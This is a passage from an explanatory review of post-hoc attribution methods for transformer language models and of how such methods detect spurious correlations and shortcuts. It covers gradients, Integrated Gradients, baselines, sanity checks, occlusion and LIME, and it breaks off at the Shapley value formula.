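# Post-hoc explanations of transformer language models and the problem of spurious correlations

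## What post-hoc explanations and spurious correlations are

A post-hoc explanation is an account, computed after training, of the output of a model that was not built to explain itself. For language models, it is usually a score for each input word that measures how much the word mattered to the output. Engineers want these scores partly because models learn spurious correlations, which are links between a feature of the input and the correct answer that hold in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. For example, a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may rely on a phrase like "3 out of 10" and make little use of the other two hundred words. An explanation can reveal this reliance, but it can also omit the phrase or highlight one that does not affect the output.

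### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) that it learned in training. The model also needs information about each token's position, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same tokens.

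The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. The model computes a query from the vector at one position, and a key and a value from the vector at every position it can draw on. The better the query matches a key, the larger the weight on the corresponding value. The weights sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Each layer runs several of these operations, or heads, side by side. The second part, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update, without some details of normalisation, as

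$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of attention and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward network. After a few layers, the vector that began as the embedding of "not" also carries information from the words around it. That is one reason why nobody can read the importance of a word straight off the network.

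A model that generates text finishes by multiplying the last vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. In the notation of *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), the result for token $w$ is

$$\text{logit}_w = x_t^{L} U_w$$

where $x_t^{L}$ is the output of the last layer and $U_w$ is the column for $w$. A logit is a raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

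Much of the research on explanations concerns classifiers, whose final step is slightly different. The models studied are usually BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a version that Facebook trained for longer and on more text. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard setup, in which BERT places a special token at the start of the sentence and a final linear layer converts that token's last vector into one logit for each class, here "hate" and "non-hate".

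### What an attribution is, and who wants one

An attribution is a set of scores, one per input part, that estimate how much each part contributed to a chosen output. The output must be specified because the same word can raise the logit for "positive" and lower the one for "negative". For the sentence "a dull plot but superb acting" and the "positive" logit, a method might return a large positive score for "superb", a negative one for "dull" and one near zero for "plot". A saliency map displays the scores as highlights over the text.

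Explanation methods compute different things, and their results can differ a great deal. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applies four common methods to one BERT classifier and one sentence from a film review that contains the name "eastwood". One method gives the name the highest score in the sentence, two give it the lowest, and the fourth scores it in between. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to associate certain names with good reviews would not know from these scores whether it has.

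Debugging of that sort is the best-documented use. Bastings and colleagues note that heatmaps in medical imaging helped uncover classifiers that relied on doctors' marks or tags on the image. An auditor may want to know whether a word such as "Muslim" drives a moderation system's decisions. People affected by a decision want a reason for it, and so do officials who act on a model's advice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) lists lawful and health-critical guarantees alongside debugging. Of these users, developers can most easily test a suspicious highlight, because they can edit the text and run the model again, which someone whose post a moderation system has removed usually can't do.

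### Spurious correlations and shortcuts in text

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, illustrate spurious correlation with a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if every X-ray of a young child carries it, a model can predict age from the tag. They add that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise, since co-occurrence alone isn't enough to tell.

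A shortcut is a decision rule that a model has learned from such a correlation. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had learned location instead of shape. Ordinary test sets come from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works in training also works in testing, and only data that break the pattern reveal it.

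In language, the best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To build large datasets for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers often contradicted a premise by negating it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. A simple classifier that never saw the premise still chose the right label for 67% of the examples in one dataset, SNLI, and about 53% in another, MultiNLI, where always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic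 Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every example containing the phrase "nobody is" is a contradiction. Models see few training examples that could correct this association. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that in only 1,521 of 206,175 MultiNLI training examples does the hypothesis contain one of those four negation words and follow from the premise.

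These figures describe the data, and a model may not use every correlation in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested which patterns models use by having a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspect pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a negation word as when it does not. Removing those words lowered the predicted probability of contradiction by 7.9 percentage points on average, and both BERT and RoBERTa depended on them. A narrower pattern, a premise with a word like "there" or "is" followed by a hypothesis with "no" or "none", has a higher odds ratio of 5.39. BERT relied on this pattern too, but RoBERTa's predictions moved by less than 3 points, an effect that could not be distinguished from zero. Two models trained on the same data can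 therefore use different correlations, and counting words in the dataset would not reveal the difference.

Toxicity detection is a second case, with more obvious victims. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined classifiers for abusive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in their training data but only 0.5% of comments overall, and early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The correlation is real, because people do use the word in abuse, but the word is not what makes a comment abusive. Those classifiers were convolutional networks, an older design, but transformers have the same fault. Kennedy and colleagues found that a BERT classifier flagged as hate speech a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa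 that contained the word "black". On 12,500 *Times* texts chosen because they mention social groups like these, and presumably free of hate speech, the classifier was right only 78% of the time. Developers have reduced the problem, but *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found some of the bias still present in a later version of Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, after its makers had worked to remove it.

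The third case comes from film reviews. The labels in IMDB, a standard collection, are based on the reviewers' own scores, with 7 or more out of 10 counted as positive and 4 or less as negative (*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, 2022). Some reviewers also type the score into the review, so the text contains the answer. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, searched for small edits that would reverse the predictions of a RoBERTa classifier that was 95.9% accurate. One review of a war film praised the characters and called the acting outstanding, but changing "7/10" to "4/10" at the end was enough to make the classifier label it negative. Among 902 very small edits, those aimed at a negative prediction removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency would predict.

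Whether this last correlation is spurious depends on what the developer wants the model to do. A reviewer who types "7/10" has stated an opinion, and a person skimming for the verdict would look there too. But relying on the number is a shortcut if the developer wants a model that understands what reviewers write, including the many who give no number. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

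Larger models still have this problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models rely on spurious correlations between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area.

### Faithful, plausible, and three ways it can go

People often confuse an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually relied on, and plausibility as the degree to which it convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation gives the real basis for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

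Asking users whether an explanation helps does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already knew what the model relied on would not need the explanation. The remaining option is to test the explanation against the model's behaviour, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the explanation must be able to fail the test. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass for every model and input, and would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is in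 particular cases than declare it faithful or unfaithful.

The review of the war film shows how one of the two qualities can be present without the other. Suppose one sentiment classifier relies on the numerical rating at the end of the review, as the one Ross and colleagues studied seems to, and a second gives the same verdict whatever the rating is. Both classify the review as positive, and a developer asks for an attribution in each case.

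If the attribution for the first classifier highlights "7/10", the explanation has correctly revealed a fault in the model, its reliance on a shortcut. A user may instead conclude that the explanation method is broken, because a highlight on four characters at the end of a thoughtful review looks silly. If the attribution highlights "impressed" and "outstanding" but not the rating, it misses the shortcut the model relies on, yet most readers would find it more convincing.

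The second classifier ignores the number, so a highlight on "7/10" is a false alarm that could lead the developer to reject a sound model or spend a week removing ratings from the training data. An identical highlight can appear when a classifier does rely on the number. Likewise, highlights on "impressed" and "outstanding" may describe the second classifier accurately or miss the first classifier's reliance on the rating. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs evidence about the model from outside the explanation.

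Independent evidence sometimes supports an attribution. Kennedy and colleagues computed attributions for their BERT hate-speech classifier and found "muslim", "jews" and "mexican" among the twenty words with the highest average scores. When they deleted 25 such group words from the training and test texts, accuracy on the *Times* texts rose from 78% to 90%, which supports the finding that the classifier had been relying on those words. But attributions can also be misleading. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods for image classifiers could indicate dependence on a planted signal even when the model did not use it. They also found that shortcuts are hard to spot for someone who does not know what to look for. This is partly because an attribution describes only one input at a time. If a review contains no rating, its attribution cannot show that the classifier relies heavily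 on ratings in other reviews.

### Two meanings of "the model's reasoning"

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a faithful explanation as one that reflects the model's reasoning process, and then ask what a model's reasoning process would be. The phrase can mean which inputs the output depends on, that is, what would have to be different in the review for the verdict to change. It can also mean the internal steps that produced the output, and the layers and attention heads that carried them out.

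Two classifiers can depend on the input in the same way but differ in their internal steps. Suppose both rely on the rating in a review, such as "7/10", and return the same verdict on every possible review. In one, an attention head in an early layer copies the digit "7" to the special token at the start, and the later layers do little more than pass it along. The other first combines "7", "/" and "10" into a single quantity and compares it with a threshold much later. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. These classifiers are a counterexample if "reasoning process" means internal steps, but if it means dependence on the input, models that make identical predictions on every input can hardly differ in their reasoning.

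Attribution to input words addresses the first meaning, though mathematical results show that the scores from some widely used methods can be insufficient even for that. Mechanistic interpretability addresses the second by trying to work out the computation inside the network. Related methods score attention heads and feed-forward blocks instead of words. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) is one of these, and it makes use of the fact that each block adds its output to the running vector. A developer can learn from a faithful highlight on "7/10" what to change in the review to change the verdict, but not how the network got from those characters to "positive".

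## Gradient scores and Integrated Gradients

A classifier computes its logit from the token embeddings using additions, multiplications and mostly smooth functions, so we can use calculus to find how fast the logit changes when any one number in an embedding changes. Developers already compute such derivatives to train the model, and every deep learning library includes software for this. The simplest attribution methods turn these derivatives directly into scores. Integrated Gradients, which three researchers at Google introduced in 2017, averages them over many altered versions of the input.

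### From one logit to one score per token

The computation begins with a chosen output, such as the "positive" logit for a film review. The model runs forward on the review, and the software keeps the values from every layer. It then works backwards from the logit to the first layer, multiplying the derivatives of successive steps together as the chain rule requires. It stops at the embeddings, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount but its vector can. The result for token $i$ is a gradient vector

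$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

where $x_i$ is the token's embedding and $f_c$ is the logit for class $c$. If embeddings have 768 entries, as in the standard BERT model, $g_i$ has 768 entries too. Each is the rate at which the logit rises as the matching entry of the embedding rises. A single backward pass produces the vectors for all the tokens.

Nobody can read 768 numbers per word, so developers reduce each vector to one. Bastings and colleagues compare these four reductions, in which $d$ is the number of entries:

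| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | $\sum_j \lvert g_{ij} \rvert$ | The fastest the logit can rise if every entry of the embedding may move up or down by the same tiny amount |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_j g_{ij}^2}$ | The fastest the logit can rise if the embedding moves a tiny distance in the steepest direction |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_{ij}$ | The average rate of change when a single entry rises |
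| Gradient times input | $g_i \cdot x_i$ | A straight-line estimate of how far the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero |

Suppose a token has the two-entry embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (3, −4). The gradient's L1 norm is 7, its L2 norm is 5, its mean is −0.5, and gradient times input is 6 − 4 = 2. The norms discard the sign, so a word that pushes hard towards "negative" can get the same score as one that pushes hard towards "positive". The other two scores keep a sign, but positive and negative terms can cancel. With the embedding (4, 3), gradient times input would be exactly zero, although the logit is sensitive to both entries. The mean is also hard to interpret because the individual entries of an embedding have no agreed meaning.

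These differences help explain why Bastings and colleagues found conflicting scores for "eastwood". The L2 norm of the gradient ranked the name highest, while gradient times input ranked it lowest. Both rankings can be correct, because the logit may be very sensitive to a word that counts against the predicted class.

Some developers take the gradient of the probability instead of the logit. In a classifier that converts one logit into a probability $p$ with the sigmoid function, the gradient of the probability is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the logit. That factor is the same for every token, so the ranking of tokens doesn't change. With a softmax over several classes, the ranking can change because a token may raise one class's probability by lowering another class's logit.

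### Two redundant cues

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and this causes trouble when a text contains more evidence than the model needs. Imagine a review with two cue phrases, either of which is enough for a positive verdict. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strength of each cue, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let the output be

$$f(a,b) = \min(a+b,\ 1)$$

With both cues present, $a + b$ is 2 and the output is 1. Weakening either cue slightly leaves the sum well above 1, so the output stays at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. The attribution misses both cues, even though the output depends on nothing else. Researchers call this flatness saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate it with an equivalent function of one variable in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and designed Integrated Gradients partly to deal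 with it.

Their method needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

With the baseline (0, 0), both cues in the example have strength $\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, and their sum is $2\alpha$. The output rises and the gradient for each cue is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5. After that, the output is flat and both gradients are 0. Each cue's average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the cue's distance from the baseline, which is 1, gives a score of 0.5. For a real model, the software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a number of points, and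 Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough.

The two scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline. Integrated Gradients has this property, called completeness, whenever the function is reasonably smooth along the line from the baseline to the input. However, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) found it unreliable in a model that routes tokens to different sub-networks.

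Integrated Gradients divides a total change in output among the inputs, so a score of 0.5 is one cue's share of that change. Deleting one cue would not halve the output, because $f(0,1)$ is still 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores of this kind can be no better than guessing at predicting the effect of an edit. The zero gradients correctly show that slightly weakening either cue has no effect.

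The even split depends on the straight line. A route that first raises $a$ from 0 to 1 and then raises $b$ would give 1 to the first cue and 0 to the second, and these scores also add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), however, Integrated Gradients from zero assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while averaging over both orders of adding the inputs assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the mathematical case for the method also involves choices, since the several sets of axioms that lead to Integrated Gradients each fix the type of attribution and the path in advance.

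### Saturation inside a transformer

Transformers also have flat regions, because attention weights come from a softmax, which hardly responds to changes in its inputs once one token has nearly all the weight. If a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives one 99%, the derivative of that weight with respect to its score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. Little gradient then passes back through the attention scores, even if they determined the answer.

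*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a remedy by Edin and colleagues, who consider this a major reason why gradient attribution fails in language models. They leave the forward pass unchanged but use the derivative of a softmax with halved scores in the backward pass. In the two-token example, this raises the derivative to about 0.04. However, the result is no longer the model's true gradient.

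Integrated Gradients avoids saturation only if its path crosses the region where the output changes. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that in language models the output can be nearly flat along the whole path, so that important tokens get scores that are too low. In the example with redundant cues, this happens if the baseline is (1, 0), which still contains one of the cues. The output is then 1 at every point on the path, so both scores are zero.

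### The choice of baseline

An all-black picture is a common baseline for images. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's output on the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores account for the whole prediction. For text, they suggest replacing each embedding with a vector of zeros. Other options include the average embedding and the embeddings of special tokens, such as the padding token, which fills short texts out to a fixed length, or the mask token, which marks a hidden word during BERT's training.

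Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues against using the padding token as a baseline. The model never learns a useful embedding for it, so its vector might lie close to that of a meaningful word. If it lay close to "dull", for example, the scores would measure how the review differs from a row of "dull"s. The mask token is a more natural way to represent absence, because the model learns during training to treat it as a stand-in for any word. However, some models, including GPT-2, have no mask token.

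The choice of baseline has a large effect on Integrated Gradients. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) used a padding baseline with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They removed the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured the average fall in the predicted probability. For Integrated Gradients, the fall was 0.248. Enguehard followed much the same procedure with the mask token as the baseline, and the fall was 0.445. Gradient times input, which needs no baseline, scored 0.112 in both papers, so the new baseline probably accounts for most of the improvement. Switching from the padding baseline to the mask baseline would improve the method more than most published refinements do.

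Integrated Gradients gives a score of exactly zero to any token whose vector is the same in the baseline and the input, however much the model relies on that token, because the method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the two vectors.

### Paths through points that are not words

Word embeddings are scattered points, so a straight line from "good" to the mask token passes through vectors that don't correspond to any word. The model was never trained on such vectors, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles language. Sanyal and Ren found that, on SST2, the average distance between points on the path and the nearest real word was 0.302 for BERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa.

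Their alternative, Discretized Integrated Gradients, keeps the path closer to real words. Starting at the original word, the algorithm selects the next point from the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then adjusts that neighbour's vector so that every entry lies between those of the original word and the baseline, and repeats the search from the adjusted vector. One version of the algorithm reduced the average distance to 0.249 for BERT and 0.460 for RoBERTa. Sanyal and Ren report that their method did best in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three sets of film reviews.

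Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline. This time, removing the top-scoring words lowered the predicted probability more for plain Integrated Gradients than for the discretized version in all nine combinations. Distance from real words therefore seems to matter less than Sanyal and Ren supposed, at least by this measure. Researchers have nevertheless kept working on curved paths, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) proposes one that ends at the mask token.

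Enguehard suspects a different problem. Integrated Gradients changes all the words at once, so halfway along the path every word is halfway between the baseline and its real embedding, and the blend may mean something quite different from the original sentence. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and keeps the others as they are. It beat plain Integrated Gradients in seven of the nine combinations, but it needs a separate path for every word. Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT took about five days on one graphics card. Using fewer points on each path reduces the computation. With 10 points per word on SST2, the method needed about as much computation as Integrated Gradients with 250 points and still scored higher.

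The sequential method does not satisfy completeness for the text as a whole. Enguehard shows that a word's score, before rescaling, equals the output on the full text minus the output with only that word masked. A developer could compute this difference by masking the word and running the model again. The method therefore cannot detect redundant cues. In the example above, masking either cue alone leaves the output at 1, so both would score zero, as they do with the plain gradient.

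### Randomizing the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test of explanation methods that does not require knowing what a model relies on. The test compares a method's map for the trained network with its map for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the two maps are the same, the map cannot describe what the model learned in training.

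"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" computed saliency maps for a set of pictures using trained image classifiers. It then replaced the classifiers' weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from top to bottom, and compared the new maps with the originals after each layer. A second test trained networks on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

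The plain gradient passed both tests because it changed substantially in each. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed much the same even when every layer was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained model.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still recognisable in the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar when they ignored signs, but with signs included, its correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. They attribute the remaining similarity to the multiplication by the input, since a picture of a bird multiplied by random numbers still has the outline of a bird.

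In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly replied to an earlier version of the study. In a typical picture of a handwritten digit, nearly 80% of the pixels are black, and against a black baseline these pixels score exactly zero for any network. These shared zeros raise the correlation. Among the remaining pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 when the signs of the scores were ignored, the same as they found for an image multiplied by random numbers, and to zero when the signs were kept. They claimed only that this test had not shown the method to be untrustworthy.

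Other researchers have questioned the randomization test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes when the task is designed so that different models must rely on different objects. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps don't resemble each other. They also point out that randomized upper layers still receive their input from trained lower layers. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the output cannot depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. When they covered parts of images and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient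 times input and Integrated Gradients, although it ranks below them in the randomization test.

The test is therefore more useful for identifying suspect methods than for ranking methods. An explanation that stays the same whatever the model's weights is useless for debugging, but one that changes a lot may just be noisy. Binder and colleagues add that randomizing a layer changes a network's behavior little if the network has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Transformers also have skip connections, which add each block's output to a running vector, so this objection probably applies to them.

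Two groups have repeated the test on language transformers, with results that seem to conflict. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, fine-tuned BERT on SST2 and randomized it from the top down. Randomizing just the first layer brought the median similarity between the new and original Integrated Gradients scores close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference from images to how the method produces one score per word. Summing over the entries of an embedding lets positive and negative values cancel, and embeddings have no visible outline to preserve.

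Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested four transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, on four datasets. They randomized only the small classification layers on top and kept the trained transformer beneath. For each model, they took the quarter of tokens with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Choosing tokens at random would give an overlap of about 14%. With Integrated Gradients, the trained and randomized models overlapped by 50% on average. Two trained models that differed only in their random starting weights overlapped only slightly more, at 56%. With the plain gradient, the overlap was 69% between the trained and randomized models and 68% between the two trained models, so its top-scoring words could not be used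 to tell whether the classification layers had learned anything.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that Zafar and colleagues reduced each vector to its L2 norm, which cannot be negative, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues added up signed values. Random classification layers scramble whether a word counts for or against a class, but the transformer underneath still determines which words have much influence. A developer who looks only at the size of the scores may therefore be seeing mostly what BERT learned before it was trained on reviews. The norm can still be useful for other purposes. Zafar and colleagues found that ranking words by the norm instead of by a signed score usually let them change a prediction by deleting fewer words. Bastings and colleagues found that choices like this can strongly affect whether a method finds a planted shortcut.

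The 56% overlap between two trained models is a problem in itself. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for two models that have the same outputs on every possible input, but retrained models only agree on most real texts. They may differ on the interpolated inputs between the baseline and the text, which also affect the scores.

### Whether steep gradients mark the features a model uses

A method can pass the randomization test and still highlight the wrong parts of the input. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) used image classifiers to test the common assumption that inputs with larger plain gradients matter more to the prediction.

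One study ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient and made two new datasets, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked pixels. It then trained a new network on each and compared their accuracies. If larger gradients mark more useful pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate. This held for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers. For standard deeper networks trained on two other photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels.

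Retraining shows what information the pixels contain, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew what a network should use. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other contained a fixed, uninformative pattern. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients wrongly highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

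The cause seems to be that the digit could appear in either place. When Shah and colleagues always put it at the top, the gradients highlighted only the top block. In this effect, which they call feature leakage, the gradient for one image highlights places that carry the answer in other images. For a simplified version of the task and a very wide network with one hidden layer, they prove that some optimal classifier has a gradient that is equally large at every position where the signal can occur and zero elsewhere.

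The gradients in this experiment are mathematically correct. A small change in the empty position could move the logit, because the network responds to digits that appear there. The mistake is to read sensitivity to a change as reliance on what is already there. In text, the gradient at "the" could similarly be large because moving its vector towards "terrible" would change the prediction, even though "the" itself contributes nothing. Shah and colleagues did not test language models, so it is unclear how often this happens in text. They found that networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their input largely avoided the problem.

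### Gradient methods on large language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT-sized classifiers. Later comparisons on larger models generally favour Integrated Gradients over the plain gradient. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to identify the tokens that most influence a model's answer, then uses them to steer the model. It finds Integrated Gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* compares methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a faithfulness score based on masking tokens. Integrated Gradients scored 14.6 on recalling facts and 61.6 on reading comprehension, against 8.7 and 29.2 for gradient times input. On IMDB reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words, the scores fell to 11.1 and 1.7, respectively. Spurious cues in long texts may be easier to find than this result suggests if they are as concentrated as a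 rating at the end of a review.

Some researchers are adapting gradient methods to models that generate text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes that plain gradient maps are often noisy, and extends gradient attribution from a single logit to the full set of next-token probabilities. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a method that combines gradients with attention weights for each new token. It also warns that a method can look more faithful in a masking test merely because the masked text retains more information.

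*DMDIntel* (2026) reports that masking the tokens Integrated Gradients ranked highest sharply lowered accuracy on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. However, the method concentrated on a small set of explicitly toxic words and left out words that were important in context. The drop in accuracy suggests that the models rely on the toxic words and that the method was correct to highlight them. Leaving out the context words is an error only if the models use those words too.

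## Removing words: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Unlike gradient methods, which need access to a model's internal calculations, occlusion, LIME and SHAP need only its outputs. They remove words, run the model on what remains, and turn the changes in output into scores. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed an early version of this procedure for language models, which erased words, phrases or hidden units. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP remove different combinations of words, but all need a rule for what replaces a missing word. This rule can let a correlation in the data affect the scores even if the model ignores that correlation.

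### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one word and records the change in output:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. A text of $n$ words needs $n+1$ runs of the model. The score is easy to interpret, because it is exactly what would happen if someone deleted that word. But occlusion, like the plain gradient, gives zero to both of two redundant cues. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that deleting a single word has only a marginal effect on the accuracy of BERT classifiers, so there is often little change for occlusion to measure.

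### LIME

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. The software makes thousands of copies of the text, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the output from the words present:

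$$\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a list with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word removed. $D$ measures the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The fitted weight $w_i$ is the score of word $i$. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the surrogate to a fixed number of words so that a person can read the result.

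The time an explanation takes depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a random forest's prediction on a laptop in under three seconds, but a large image network's prediction took about ten minutes. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) timed several methods on transformers in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. LIME with 5,000 copies took 3.93 seconds per text, and Integrated Gradients took 0.02 seconds.

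One of the first uses of LIME was to expose a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of new posts correctly. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the post headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was a support vector machine, a much simpler model than a transformer, and its only input was which words were present.

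A linear surrogate suits such a model better than it suits a model in which words change each other's meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly non-linear even close to the original text. Developers can detect this by measuring how badly the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on the altered copies.

### Shapley values and SHAP

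SHAP borrows a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The words are the players, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in the set $S$ are present. Imagine adding the words to an empty text in a random order. Each word's contribution is the change in output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

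$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

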